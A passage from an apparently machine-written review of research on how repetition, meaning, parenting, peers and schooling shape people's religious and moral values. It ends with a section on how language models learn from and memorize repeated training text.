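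Kreplin and colleagues conclude that meditation increased compassion only in comparison with waiting lists, and only when a co-author of the study had taught it. Their figures support a weaker conclusion about waiting lists, because the estimated effect on compassion was 0.36 against a waiting list and 0.37 against another activity. The second estimate was not significant only because it was much less precise. The teacher may matter more, since the effect was 0.42 when a co-author taught the course and 0.26 otherwise, but this difference was not significant. The quality of the trials is a bigger worry, because the reviewers rated most of them weak and none strong. A large, careful trial could still overturn the findings on compassion.

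### Recited and improvised prayer in the scanner

Brain scans might show whether people attend less to words they know by heart. In 2009 Schjoedt and colleagues scanned Danish Christians as they said the Lord's Prayer, prayed in their own words, recited a rhyme and made wishes to Santa Claus. Improvised prayer produced more activity than the Lord's Prayer in regions people use to work out what someone else is thinking, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. The researchers suggested that talking to God in one's own words engages the brain much as talking to another person does.

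The 2026 review *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices* treats the scans as an indication that believers process sincere prayer as "genuine interpersonal communication", and links the activity during formal prayer to verbal rehearsal. That link doesn't show that people who recite the Lord's Prayer are only moving their lips.

That conclusion depends on inferring thoughts from which brain regions are active, which is risky because most regions are involved in several mental processes. The temporoparietal junction, for example, is also active when attention shifts to something unexpected. To infer what people are thinking from its activity, researchers would need to know how often it is active when people are thinking about something else.

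*Monitoring the neural activity associated with praying in Sahaja Yoga meditation* (Perez-Diaz, Barrós-Loscertales and colleagues, 2023), which Schjoedt co-authored, used an adapted version of the same design. Its 16 participants were experienced in Sahaja Yoga, a form of meditation that borrows prayers from several religions. No brain region was more active during prayer than during the secular tasks. The right temporoparietal junction was more active during the Lord's Prayer than during improvised prayer, the opposite of what one would expect from the Danish study. The researchers suggest that reduced frontal activity may reflect surrender to God. This may be true, but if more activity can be read as conversation with God and less as surrender to him, almost any scan could be taken as evidence that prayer is sincere.

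Some findings may be due to chance and need no interpretation. *The convergent neuroscience of Christian prayer and attachment relationships* (2025) lists 13 imaging studies of prayer. Six of the articles did not correct for testing many places in the brain, which makes false positives likely, and two of those six had only six participants each.

*Neural correlates of religious behavior related to Christianity* (2025), an imaging meta-analysis, includes a study in which Christians had more activity in the caudate, part of the brain's reward system, during both the Lord's Prayer and personal prayer, but not when they recited a rhyme or addressed Santa Claus. If this activity reflects reward, a prayer known by heart need not become tedious to the people who say it. But the study scanned people in one session, after they had already been praying for years, so it can't show whether either kind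 of prayer had changed their values.

### Separating repetition from everything else

None of these trials isolated the effect of repetition, which would require giving everyone the same practice and explanation and varying only how often they did it. Hobson and colleagues came closest, but they varied the frequency across separate experiments.

Several trials recorded how much each person practised. Zeng, Chio and colleagues (2017), in *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*, reviewed 22 courses that used loving-kindness and related Buddhist meditations. They found few significant links between the amount of practice and the results, and more than half of the links were significant in only five of the studies. This is weak evidence that repetition has little effect, because people decide for themselves how much to practise, and someone who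 finds the meditation difficult might practise more to make up for it. But *Neural mechanisms of attitude change toward stigmatized individuals* also cites experiments in which a brief session of loving-kindness improved attitudes to homeless people and reduced implicit racial bias. If one session can do this, it is unclear what six weeks of daily wishes add, except perhaps a longer-lasting effect, and nobody tracked the effects for long.

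Researchers can vary meaning more easily than repetition, by giving people different explanations of the same exercise. In Centering Prayer, people sit quietly and return to a chosen word whenever their thoughts wander. *Centering and flourishing* (2024) reports a trial that presented this to one group as a Christian practice and to another as a secular one, while a third group just paid attention to their daily lives. A day after the trial ended, the groups did not differ significantly in wellbeing or in how their beliefs had changed. This is weak evidence that meaning is unimportant, because the practice had almost no detectable effect with either explanation. Hobson and colleagues' second experiment also removed the reference to an ancient culture, but it changed the rituals too, so it did not test meaning alone.

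None of these trials followed people for more than a few months, and most relied on self-reports. The schedules also differed from those of ordinary worship. Luhrmann's participants prayed for 12 hours in a month. Someone who says the Lord's Prayer once a day, taking half a minute each time, needs about four years to reach 12 hours and will have said it more than 1,400 times. A month of concentrated prayer involves far more attention on each occasion and far fewer repetitions, so its effects may be a poor guide to those of four years of daily recitation.

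## Surveys and long-term studies of religious and moral upbringing

Most religious people first learned their values over many years of childhood, and researchers cannot randomly assign children to devout or indifferent parents. Psychologists therefore ask people about their motives and families, or observe the same children as they grow up. These methods cover far more time than a four-week trial but make it much harder to tell what caused what.

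### Asking people why they pray

*Two Types of Religious Internalization and Their Relations to Religious Orientations* (Ryan, Rigby and King, 1993) introduced a questionnaire that separates introjected from identified motivation. The short version lists 12 reasons for religious activities, and respondents rate from 1 to 7 how true each one is of them. Among the reasons for turning to God, "I enjoy spending time with Him" counts as identified and "I would feel guilty if I didn't" as introjected. The reasons for going to church include learning new things and the feeling that "one is supposed to go".

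Suppose two brothers each pray alone every night and rate three reasons for doing so: they enjoy prayer, they find it satisfying, and they think God will disapprove if they stop. The first brother's ratings are 6, 6 and 2, and the second's are 2, 2 and 6. The first two reasons measure identified motivation and the third measures introjected motivation, so the first brother scores 6 for identified and 2 for introjected, while the second scores 2 and 6. If researchers asked only how often the brothers pray, they would find no difference between them.

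Ryan and his colleagues gave the questionnaire to four Christian samples. As Hardy, Nelson and colleagues (2022) summarize in *Adolescent Religious Motivation*, people with more introjected motivation tended to be more depressed and have lower self-esteem, while the opposite was true of identified motivation. Evangelical teenagers scored higher than a comparison group on both kinds of motivation. An intensely religious setting may therefore strengthen both guilt and conviction.

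The items do not fit the theory perfectly. Several of the "identified" reasons are about enjoyment, which self-determination theory treats as intrinsic motivation, so a nurse who drags herself to Mass after a night shift because she thinks it is right could score low on identification. Fear of other people's disapproval counts as introjected, although it is closer to external pressure. A husband who says the creed for his wife's sake might therefore score high on introjection without ever feeling guilty.

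### Motives and conduct among American teenagers

Hardy and colleagues developed a scale that avoids both problems. It has four external reasons, such as "people will criticize me if I don't do it", four introjected ones about guilt, shame and self-worth, and four identified ones, such as "I completely believe in it". They used data from five surveys of 2,982 Americans aged 12 to 18, of whom 2,185 identified with a religion. The table shows some of the average correlations, with an asterisk marking those that were not statistically significant.

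| Outcome | External | Introjected | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public religious involvement | 0.08* | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Private religious involvement | −0.03* | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Sense of purpose | −0.26 | −0.09 | 0.40 |
| Self-esteem | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0.29 |
| Civic engagement | 0.04* | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Cheating | 0.18 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| Substance use | 0.12 | 0.01* | −0.17 |
| Anxiety, depression and similar problems | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.17 |

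Teenagers with more identified motivation reported better conduct and wellbeing, and those with more external motivation mostly reported worse. Introjected motivation had little relation to conduct. The links with misconduct are weak. For example, identified motivation had a correlation of −0.15 with cheating, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation.

Hardy and colleagues also compared motives with the amount of religious practice, the closest measure of repetition in these surveys. With both in the same model, identified motivation predicted 11 of 12 outcomes, private involvement four and public involvement one. However, public involvement predicted civic engagement much better than identified motivation did. The comparison is somewhat biased towards motivation, because they corrected the motivation scores for measurement error but not the involvement scores.

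Teenagers who practised more also reported more self-control and a greater sense of purpose, and these links were stronger among those with more identified motivation. Hardy and colleagues tested 24 interactions between practice and motivation. Seven were significant, when chance alone would produce about one, but all seven were small. If the pattern is causal, religious practice benefits teenagers more when they already hold the religion's values.

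The correlation between external motivation and problems such as cheating and depression may not be causal. Parents might push a teenager to attend church because he has been caught cheating, and a depressed girl might feel pressured by what her cheerful sister sees as an invitation. The teenagers also reported most of the outcomes themselves, and someone who wants to look like a good Christian can exaggerate both her faith and her honesty. Hardy and colleagues adjusted for this tendency in only two of the five surveys.

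Older teenagers had more introjected motivation, but this may reflect differences between churches rather than guilt built up over years of religious practice. The youngest sample had by far the most Latter-day Saints, who had the least introjected motivation of the three main religious groups. Comparisons between churches also differ between studies. Sheldon found more introjected motivation among Catholic students than among Protestants, in line with the stereotype of Catholic guilt, whereas in Hardy's data Protestants had the most.

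### Parents, friends and universities

*Faith in Transition* (Ott, Vonk and Yeater, 2026) examines where these motives come from. The researchers surveyed 270 Catholic students about the parent or other caregiver who had influenced them most as children and the friend who influenced them most now. Ott (2024) gives more details in her dissertation, *Religious Value Transmission*. The sample included 148 students at a secular university in Michigan and 122 at a Catholic one in Connecticut.

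Students who recalled more religious experiences with their caregiver had more of both introjected and identified motivation. Students one standard deviation higher in identified motivation scored 0.67 higher in religious belief and 0.48 higher in religious behaviour, while introjected motivation had no detectable link with either. Childhood religious experiences seemed to carry over into adult faith partly through what students had made their own.

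Friends appeared to matter more than parents by this age. When Ott added friends and type of university to the model, the link between recalled upbringing and identified motivation fell from 0.36 to 0.14 and was no longer significant, while the link with friends was 0.47. However, devout students may choose devout friends, and Ott acknowledges that influence probably runs in both directions.

Students at the Catholic university were slightly less religious than those at the secular one. Ott suggests that a minority faith may draw believers together, and that Catholic universities may seem hypocritical when they depart from Church teaching. She adds that students at a Catholic university may compare themselves with more religious classmates and so rate their own faith lower. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations from differences in who enrolled at each university.

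Some of the strongest correlations may also come from overlapping questions. Students who said they enjoyed praying counted as having identified motivation, and those who said they prayed daily counted as having stronger belief. More seriously, the study recruited only students who still called themselves Catholic, so it excluded anyone whose upbringing had led them to leave the Church, the people for whom guilt might have mattered most.

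The measure of upbringing also combined very different experiences into a single score, including how often the caregiver had said that God loved the student and how often they had threatened suffering in the afterlife. Ott concludes that her research could not establish which kinds of parenting lead to introjected motivation and which lead to identified motivation.

### Showing a value and making love depend on it

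Brambilla and Assor (2020), in *Understanding the psychology of religion*, describe two ways parents can pass on religious values. Parents may show by example that the practice is satisfying and worthwhile, which Assor calls intrinsic value demonstration. Or they may give more affection when the child is observant and less when the child is not, which he calls conditional regard.

In a 2005 study of Jewish young people in Israel, Assor and three colleagues found that those who perceived more conditional regard from their parents (affection that depends on behavior) had more introjected motivation (acting out of guilt or pressure) but no more identified motivation (acting because they value the behavior). Conditional regard was unrelated to how observant they were. Parents who withhold affection may therefore cause guilt without making their children more observant.

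Brambilla, Assor and colleagues later surveyed young Italian Catholics and found that conditional regard again predicted introjected motivation. The strongest predictor of identified motivation was belonging to a religious group whose members lived their faith consistently, followed in order by having parents who demonstrated the value of religion, leaders who gave young people choices and listened to them, and parents who did the same. As in the American study, other young people seemed to matter at least as much as parents.

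These results agree with the laboratory work on pressure and choice, but they rely on young people's perceptions of their parents. A daughter who has come to love prayer may notice how much her mother enjoys it, while her brother, who finds it oppressive, may remember their mother's disappointment when he skipped church. Parents also react to their children, so a father may have become colder because his son lost interest in religion, rather than the other way around.

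### Actions that cost something

In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (2009), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a more general reason why example might matter. He noted that language makes it easy to deceive. Anyone can say that an unfamiliar mushroom is safe to eat, so a sensible listener waits to see whether the speaker eats it. Henrich argued that people evolved to give more weight to what others say when the speakers' actions would be against their own interests if they did not believe it. He called such actions credibility-enhancing displays.

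In Henrich's mathematical model, a belief and a practice that requires sacrifice, such as fasting, celibacy or large donations in religion, can sustain each other. People who see the sacrifice become more likely to adopt the belief, which leads them to make the sacrifice themselves, and their sacrifice then persuades others.

Suppose the couple who say the creed together have a daughter, who hears it equally often from both parents. If her mother also gives up her Saturdays to run a food bank because of her faith, the girl has reason to think her mother means the words. Her father's recitation requires almost no sacrifice, and another ten years of it would add little to its credibility.

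Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester tested the theory in *Religious actions speak louder than words* (2017) by asking American adults how much their caregivers had acted on their religion, for example by making sacrifices for it. People who recalled more of these displays were more likely to believe in God and were more certain that he exists, even after the researchers adjusted for overall religious socialization. Will Gervais, Maxine Najle and Nava Caluori (2021) compared several explanations of disbelief in a nationally representative sample of 1,417 Americans. Seeing few credible displays of faith in childhood was the strongest predictor of disbelief.

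Both studies depended on adults' memories of their childhoods, and an atheist may remember his parents as less sincere than they were. Even children who still live at home can be wrong about what their parents believe and do, as Ott noted after surveying young adolescents and their parents. Credible displays overlap with Assor's intrinsic value demonstration, but the two differ because a father who complains throughout a fast makes a credible display of his belief but hardly shows that fasting is satisfying.

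Genes are another possible explanation, because devout parents may pass on a disposition towards religion as well as setting an example. Laura Koenig and colleagues (2005) compared identical and fraternal twins, all adult American men. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for 12% of the variation in how religious the men remembered being while growing up and 44% of the variation in how religious they were as adults. The share due to the twins' shared environment, which includes their parents' example, fell from 56% to 18%.

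Upbringing still matters in ways that these percentages do not capture. They describe differences within one population, so they explain little about why a child in a Buddhist family rarely grows up to be a Baptist. But they mean that a correlation between devout parents and devout adult children overstates what parents achieve by example. Ott argues that genes are unlikely to explain why identified motivation predicts faith better than introjected motivation does, but it is hard to be sure, since people may also inherit an anxious temperament that makes them prone to guilt.

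Neither faulty memory nor shared genes can explain the results of an older experiment. In *Preaching and practicing generosity* (1970), James Bryan and Nancy Walbek had children watch an adult play a game, win prizes and either donate some to charity or keep them all. The adult also spoke in favour of generosity or greed, sometimes contradicting their own actions. The adult's actions influenced whether the children donated, while the adult's words mainly influenced what the children told others to do. A hypocritical adult could therefore teach children to praise generosity without practising it. The experiment covered one short session with a stranger, so it cannot show what a child learns from years with a hypocritical parent.

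### Hypocrisy and scandal

Hugh Turpin, Marc Andersen and Lanman (2019) introduced the term "credibility-undermining displays" for actions that suggest people do not believe what they profess. Catholic priests' sexual abuse of children and bishops' concealment of it are the most serious recent examples.

Nicolas Bottan and Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2015), in *Losing my religion*, compared religious participation in American neighbourhoods before and after a local abuse scandal became known. Participation fell and stayed lower for years, and charitable giving also fell, but the researchers found little sign that people's religious beliefs had changed. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence of causation than a survey of memories. The findings suggest that a scandal can drive people out of a church while leaving much of what they learned there intact.

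Ordinary hypocrisy may also contribute to people leaving the Church. Turpin's *Unholy Catholic Ireland* (2022), based on fieldwork and surveys, describes former Catholics who condemn the Church's abuses and also scorn neighbours who baptize their children and then ignore religion for the rest of the year. These critics see such neighbours as part of the problem. But people who have already lost their faith may look for hypocrisy to justify leaving, so their explanations do not establish why they left.

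### Eager and prompted obedience in small children

The developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska has studied how children too young to answer questionnaires take on rules. She distinguishes committed compliance, in which a toddler follows a parent's instructions eagerly and without reminders, from situational compliance, in which the toddler cooperates but stops when the parent stops prompting.

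Kochanska and her colleagues filmed mothers asking their children to put away toys and telling them not to touch some attractive ones on a shelf. Observers divided the recordings into short segments and coded how the child behaved in each. Later, the mother left the room, and the researchers watched whether the child left the forbidden toys alone. This directly tests whether the child follows a rule when the parent is absent, although a toddler may still suspect that someone is watching.

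In a study of 103 children aged two and three, Kochanska and Aksan (1995) found that those who showed more committed compliance, meaning they followed their mother's instructions willingly and without reminders, were more likely to follow the rule when alone. Situational compliance, which depends on the mother's continued prompting, did not predict this. Two children may put away the same number of toys, but the one who needs repeated reminders is less likely to continue without his mother. Committed compliance was also more common when mother and child enjoyed each other's company.

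Kochanska thinks that children who eagerly follow their mothers' rules come to see themselves as well behaved, and that this moral self-image then guides what they do. In *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization* (2002), Kochanska followed 74 children from toddlerhood until they were nearly five. To measure their moral self-image, an interviewer had two puppets describe opposite ways of behaving, such as admitting to breaking something or hiding it, and asked each child which puppet they resembled.

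The results supported the whole path for boys but not for girls. In a further study of about 100 families, published in 2010, Kochanska and colleagues found that children who had followed their parents' rules when alone tended to have a stronger moral self-image at five and a half, which in turn predicted better social behaviour a year later. This supports the later part of the path, but the evidence for the first part, from eager compliance to self-image, is weaker.

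Kochanska's results resemble survey findings about teenagers' motives, but her studies concern only a few household rules. Leaving a toy alone is not the same as adopting honesty or charity as a value. The children were also too young to say whether they obeyed out of guilt or conviction.

### What following people over time can settle

Kochanska observed the children's compliance as it happened, so her results do not depend on what adults remember. She also measured eager compliance at two, before the good behaviour at six that it was supposed to explain, so the later behaviour cannot have caused it. The sociologist Vern Bengtson's *Families and Faith* (2013) has some of the same advantages. It drew on a study of more than 350 California families that began in 1970, in which parents and children reported separately on their own religion over several decades. Children who felt close to their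 parents, particularly their fathers, were more likely to share their parents' religion.

But a stable trait can affect both the earlier and the later measurement. A toddler who controls his impulses well will find it easier to obey his mother, to leave toys alone when she is away and to behave well at school, even if obeying her taught him nothing. The genes that parents and children share can also affect both measurements, even when they are taken decades apart. Following families for longer does not rule out these explanations, but studies of twins and adopted children can help test them.

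Long-term studies also lose participants, and families who quarrel about religion may be among the first to stop returning the questionnaires. These studies do not remove selection into practice either, because devout parents choose religious schools, neighbourhoods and friends for their children. By contrast, when a government changes compulsory religious education, it changes what children encounter regardless of what their parents would have chosen.

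## Reforms, school programmes and pledges as natural experiments

When a state changes what its schools teach, children who start school just before and just after the change come from similar families but get different lessons. Researchers can estimate how the two age groups would have differed without the change by comparing the same age groups in states that kept the old lessons.

### Religious education in West Germany

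The West German constitution of 1949 made religious education a regular school subject. Nearly all pupils took it, in separate Catholic and Protestant classes with church-approved teachers. A pupil who finished secondary school had about 1,000 hours of it, more than four times the hours of physics. Between 1972 and 2004, eight of the eleven West German states began to let families choose a non-denominational subject instead, usually called ethics.

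Arold, Woessmann and Zierow (2024), in *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?*, studied these pupils as adults, using three merged national surveys with up to 58,000 respondents who had started school between 1950 and 2004. For each reforming state, they compared people who started primary school before and after the reform, then subtracted the difference between the same birth years in states that made no change at the time. The reform dates look close to arbitrary, since Conservative and Social Democratic governments introduced four reforms each and religiosity in the reforming states had not been following a different trend beforehand.

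| Outcome in adulthood | Effect of ending compulsory religious education | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | −0.071 | 0.061 |
| Church-going | −0.066 | 0.022 |
| Church membership | −0.081 | 0.066 |
| Prayer | −0.046 | 0.136 |
| Reciprocity | +0.006 | 0.748 |
| Trust in others | +0.007 | 0.816 |
| Volunteering | +0.7 percentage points | 0.792 |

All effects except the one on volunteering are in standard deviations. The *p*-values come from the more conservative of two methods, which adjusts for the small number of states.

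The reform made adults slightly less religious. The share who called themselves religious fell by 2.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 52.4%, and the share who called themselves very religious fell by 2.2 points, compared with an average of 10.9%. The people who answered the question were 45 years old on average, so their school lessons still made a difference decades later.

Membership also costs money, because German churches collect a tax from their members through the income tax, about €449 a year for someone earning €37,000. People who had gone through compulsory religious education were more likely to stay and pay it, which is some evidence that their attachment held even when it cost them money. The estimated fall in prayer, the most private of the four religious outcomes, could easily be due to chance. When Arold and colleagues compared only people from neighbouring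 counties on either side of a state border, the falls in prayer and religiosity were much larger, at about 0.17 and 0.16 standard deviations, but the effect on membership disappeared.

The overall result is fairly solid but not beyond doubt. Arold and colleagues checked it by shuffling the reform dates among the states 1,000 times. Fewer than one shuffle in ten produced a fall in religiosity as large as the real one, which is less reassuring than it sounds with only eleven states. But when they combined the four religious outcomes into a single index, the effect was significant at the 1% level. The effect was concentrated in mainly Catholic counties, where religiosity fell by 0.157 standard deviations, compared with 0.016 in Protestant ones.

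It is harder to say which part of the lessons mattered. Only about a fifth of West German pupils take ethics or a similar subject today, so the reform probably also affected pupils who stayed in religious education. Their lessons changed once pupils could choose another subject. Bavaria's Catholic syllabus didn't mention other religions in 1967 but had a whole section on them in 1979, and syllabuses generally came to include less prayer and less literal reading of the Bible. Having an alternative may also have led pupils to think it was acceptable not to be religious. Because classroom prayer declined alongside these other changes, the study cannot isolate its effect.

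### Religious identity and moral values

The lessons were supposed to teach Christian conduct as well as belief. But adults who had been free to avoid them were no less likely to volunteer, trust others or return favours. The reform also had no significant effect on their willingness to take risks or their satisfaction with life. Compulsory religious education seems to have affected whether people belonged to a church and thought of themselves as religious, but there was no sign that it affected how they treated other people.

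One explanation is that ethics classes taught the same morals. The reform let pupils choose between religious education and ethics, so those who left religious education were still taught about values. The result is good evidence that pupils don't need denominational lessons to end up as trusting or as public-spirited as their elders. But it doesn't show whether both subjects succeeded in teaching these values or both failed, because the study had no group of pupils who took neither.

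The evidence on moral outcomes is also rather limited. Life satisfaction isn't a value, and the surveys did not cover honesty or forgiveness in a way that allows comparison. Volunteering is the closest measure of conduct, but it was self-reported.

The study also couldn't have detected a modest moral effect that worked through loss of faith. If the 2.9% of people who stopped being religious each became half a standard deviation less trusting, which would be a large change, average trust would fall by only about 0.015 standard deviations. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the trust estimate is more than three times that. The study can rule out the general moral decline that some Germans feared at the time, but it can't show that religious conviction has no effect on believers' morals.

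The reform did change some behaviour outside church. People worked about 0.6 hours more a week, earned about 5% more and had slightly fewer children, though the estimates for hours and earnings are imprecise. Arold and colleagues suggest that Christian warnings about wealth may have made people less materialistic, which would mean the lessons had taught a value. But people who leave the church also pay less tax on each euro they earn and have their Sundays free, so they could work more without their values changing.

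### New textbooks in China

The Chinese government stated in official documents that it aimed to change political attitudes through schools. Provinces introduced new textbooks at different times between 2004 and 2010, so Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, could use a design much like the German one. They surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had studied the old textbooks with those who had studied the new ones, allowing for differences between provinces and between school years.

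Students who had used the new textbooks had more positive views of how China is governed and were more sceptical of free markets. An earlier version of the paper, from 2014, also reports more trust in government officials and changed views on political participation and democracy in China. To compare the two countries, Arold and colleagues calculated persuasion rates, which for Germany meant the share of religious people who lost their religiosity because of the reform. The rates were 6% for people who were at least fairly religious and 20% for the very religious, which they describe as in the range of the Chinese estimates for various attitudes. A few years of schooling can apparently change the views of a noticeable minority of students.

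Cantoni and colleagues call their evidence on behaviour mixed, so the case for internalization rests on what students said in a survey. Those answers are especially hard to interpret because the government changed the college entrance exam along with the textbooks. Students had to learn the approved answers to get into a good university, and those at Peking University had done exceptionally well. Some may have given the textbook's answer in the survey because they had learned it was the approved one, whether or not they believed it. But students of both curricula had similar reasons to be careful about what they told researchers, so general caution cannot explain the gap between them.

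Still, the result differs from the one in Syria, where people recited praise that hardly anyone believed. A textbook can present a view as an explanation of how the country works, and students who have no strong opinion about free markets may find it plausible. The German and Chinese studies both tested years of lessons, reading and examinations, which mostly repeat material in varied forms. Neither study counted how often pupils met a particular claim, so they don't show what pupils would have believed after hearing the same material half as often.

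### Seven character programmes in American schools

American researchers have tested moral teaching in schools with random assignment, so the timing of a reform is not a concern. Sparks (2010) reports in *Character Education Found to Fall Short in Federal Study* that the evaluation covered seven programmes and more than 6,000 pupils in 84 schools across six states, from the start of third grade to the end of fifth. One programme, Love in a Big World, had 30 weeks of reading, writing and discussion about traits such as honesty and self-control, along with assemblies and service projects.

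The programmes increased the amount of teaching. Between 68% and 72% of teachers in the programme schools reported using an activity to teach a character goal, compared with 20% to 36% in the other schools. But the evaluators found no improvement in pupils' behaviour, social and emotional skills, academic performance or view of their school.

In *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development*, Ruby and Doolittle (2010) pooled all seven programmes and found that two of 60 year-by-year estimates were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about three. Looking at each programme separately, they found 16 significant results out of 420, when chance would produce about 21, and seven of the 16 were harmful. But when they divided pupils by their initial risk of problems, 41 of 270 estimates were significant, about three times as many as expected by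 chance. The programmes may therefore have affected some children, although these counts do not show whether the children were better or worse off.

Supporters of the programmes had several replies. Brian Flay, who led the Chicago team testing Positive Action and is married to the programme's founder, told Sparks that effects take longer to appear in poor neighbourhoods. Mark Greenberg, who studied another of the programmes, pointed out that improvement is hard to see if 80% of pupils have no behaviour problems to begin with. Allen Ruby replied that all the local teams had agreed to the design in advance. Greta Massetti, the investigator in Buffalo, said in *Study questions effectiveness of character education* (On Board, 2010) that schools there used similar strategies whether or not they were in the programme. The evaluation therefore compared more character education with less, so it could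 not show what happens without any.

*Meeting the Challenges of Longitudinal Cluster-Based Trials in Schools* (Lewis, DuBois and colleagues, 2016) describes how hard it was to deliver Positive Action in Chicago. The programme had more than 140 lessons a year in the primary grades, each lasting 15 to 20 minutes, which comes to between 35 and 47 hours if taught in full. Teachers said they valued the programme but found it hard to prioritise when administrators were pressing them to spend the time on academic subjects. Pupils also moved often, and only 131 of the 624 present in third grade remained in eighth.

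According to Sparks, schools that delivered the programmes well did no better than the others. This weakens the defenders' otherwise reasonable explanation that poor delivery caused the weak results, but doesn't rule it out, because schools were not randomly assigned to deliver the programmes well.

The Chicago trial was also small, with 14 schools. Lewis and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect only effects of 0.28 standard deviations or more, even on the favourable assumption that pupils at the same school were hardly more alike than pupils at different schools. The trial would have missed an effect as small as the one on religiosity in Germany. Over six years, the team nevertheless reported less violence and substance use and fewer disciplinary incidents in schools with Positive Action. Some of these outcomes were self-reported by pupils, and Lewis and colleagues acknowledge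 that pupils might report better behaviour because the programme had taught them that it was desirable, which would be compliance. School disciplinary records are harder to explain in this way.

The null results may also be because the seven programmes got teachers to talk more about character but did not change how they behaved, such as how often they modelled polite behaviour or involved pupils in decisions. If example matters at school as it seems to at home, more talk about respect may not have been enough to change the pupils.

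### A promise made once

Virginity pledges involve almost no repetition. A teenager promises, usually in public, to abstain from sex until marriage, and may never repeat the promise. In *Promising the Future*, Bearman and Brückner (2001) write that more than 2.5 million American adolescents had pledged since 1993, when a movement sponsored by the Southern Baptist Church began. Using a large national survey, they found that pledgers started having sex later than other teenagers. In POV's *Interviews*, Bearman said that the delay was about 18 months, controlling for the usual predictors.

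The delay appeared only at some ages, and only in schools with some pledgers but not too many. Bearman and Brückner explain this by treating the pledge as part of an identity movement, so that it means something only when it sets the pledger apart. If a public promise worked simply by binding the person who made it, the number of other pledgers at school should not matter. Their result looks more like identification in Kelman's sense, a commitment that depends on a relationship with a group. It would also be discouraging for schools that have every pupil say the same pledge, since saying it sets no one apart.

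Even before they pledge, teenagers who take a virginity pledge tend to be more religious and more disapproving of sex before marriage than other teenagers. Earlier studies had adjusted for such differences by regression, which can be unreliable when the groups are very different. Rosenbaum (2009), in *Patient Teenagers?*, instead matched pledgers with non-pledgers who had been similar on more than 100 characteristics before anyone pledged, including religiosity and attitudes to sex. Five years later, the 289 pledgers and their 645 matches did not differ in rates of premarital sex or age at first sex, but pledgers were less likely to use contraception.

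This makes it doubtful that the pledge itself delayed sex much. Matching can only account for characteristics the survey measured, and Rosenbaum's average could hide an effect in schools where pledgers were a small minority. Her comparison is still the fairer one, because it is between devout teenagers who pledged and those who did not.

The most striking result is that five years later, 82% of the pledgers said they had never taken a pledge. Some may have forgotten a promise made at a church event with friends, and others may have preferred not to remember one they had broken. In an earlier study, from 2006, Rosenbaum found that pledgers who later had sex were more likely to deny having pledged. Repeating the pledge would probably have kept people from forgetting it, but it is less clear that it would have kept them from disowning it.

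### Saying a pledge every day

A school pledge of allegiance should be ideal for studying recitation. An American child who says the Pledge 180 days a year for 13 years will say it 2,340 times. At about 15 seconds each time, that is roughly ten hours in total, a hundredth of the time German pupils spent in religious education.

Good studies of the pledge's effects seem to be lacking. No well-known study separates daily recitation from the rest of a patriotic upbringing, and research on national symbols doesn't fill the gap. In 2011, Travis Carter and colleagues reported that a single glimpse of an American flag shifted people's political views towards the Republican Party, but when the Many Labs project tried to reproduce the immediate effect in 36 samples, it found essentially nothing. In any case, seeing a flag once is very different from promising loyalty to it every morning.

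After the September 2001 attacks, several states passed laws requiring schools to set aside time for the Pledge, so differences between states offer a possible natural experiment. But many schools already recited it, and the states passed these laws during a surge of patriotism that would have affected children anyway. Because the Supreme Court ruled in 1943 that public schools cannot force pupils to take part, comparing children who recite the Pledge with those who stay silent would mostly measure differences between their families.

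A trial would be more informative. Researchers could randomly assign schools to recite a pledge daily, recite it weekly or spend the same time discussing what it means, then offer pupils a private chance to give up something for a public cause. It would need a great many schools, because 1,000 hours of lessons had such a small effect in Germany.

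## How language models learn from repeated text

Researchers can run a version of that trial on language models fairly easily. They can train identical copies of a model on the same text, varying the number of repetitions, and test what each copy has learned. They don't have to separate the effect of repetition from the influence of family or neighbours. Most of these experiments concern facts rather than values, but they show what repetition can and can't do to a model.

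### Learning to predict a passage

Suppose a developer trains a model on the Nicene Creed. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "maker of heaven and", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training algorithm then looks at the token that actually comes next, "earth", and calculates the loss:

loss = −ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to "earth". For every token in the passage, the algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss.

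The adjustment is larger when the model gave the correct token a lower probability, *p*. The model gives each token a score before converting the scores to probabilities, and training pushes the correct token's score up with a strength of 1 − *p*. The probabilities below are invented, but the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Probability of "earth" | Loss | Push on the score of "earth" |
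|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

By the time the model gives "earth" a probability of 0.99, the push toward that word is about a hundredth as strong as it was at the start, so rereading a memorized passage teaches the model very little.

The loss is equally low whether the model predicts a word by rote or in some more useful way. For example, a clothes shop's handbook might say staff must never flatter a customer. A model trained on the handbook might be able to complete that sentence, answer a new employee's question about the rule, or tell a customer that a coat doesn't suit him. The loss measures only completion, so experimenters have to test the other two abilities separately.

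### Repeating the same words

Language models are better at completing a passage when it is repeated in their training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) found that memorization rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 3 copies to 30 adds about as much as going from 30 to 300. Larger models also memorize more. According to a survey, *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), a tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages that models could reproduce. When Carlini and colleagues repeated their analysis on other families of models, the effect of model size held up well, but the effect of duplicates was less clear because of quirks in the training data.

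Memorizing some passages can make a model worse at predicting other text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) repeated a small part of the training data and measured how well models predicted unseen text. Performance got worse and then partly recovered as the number of repeats rose. They described the damage as equivalent to using a smaller model, and connected it to weaker induction heads, the parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

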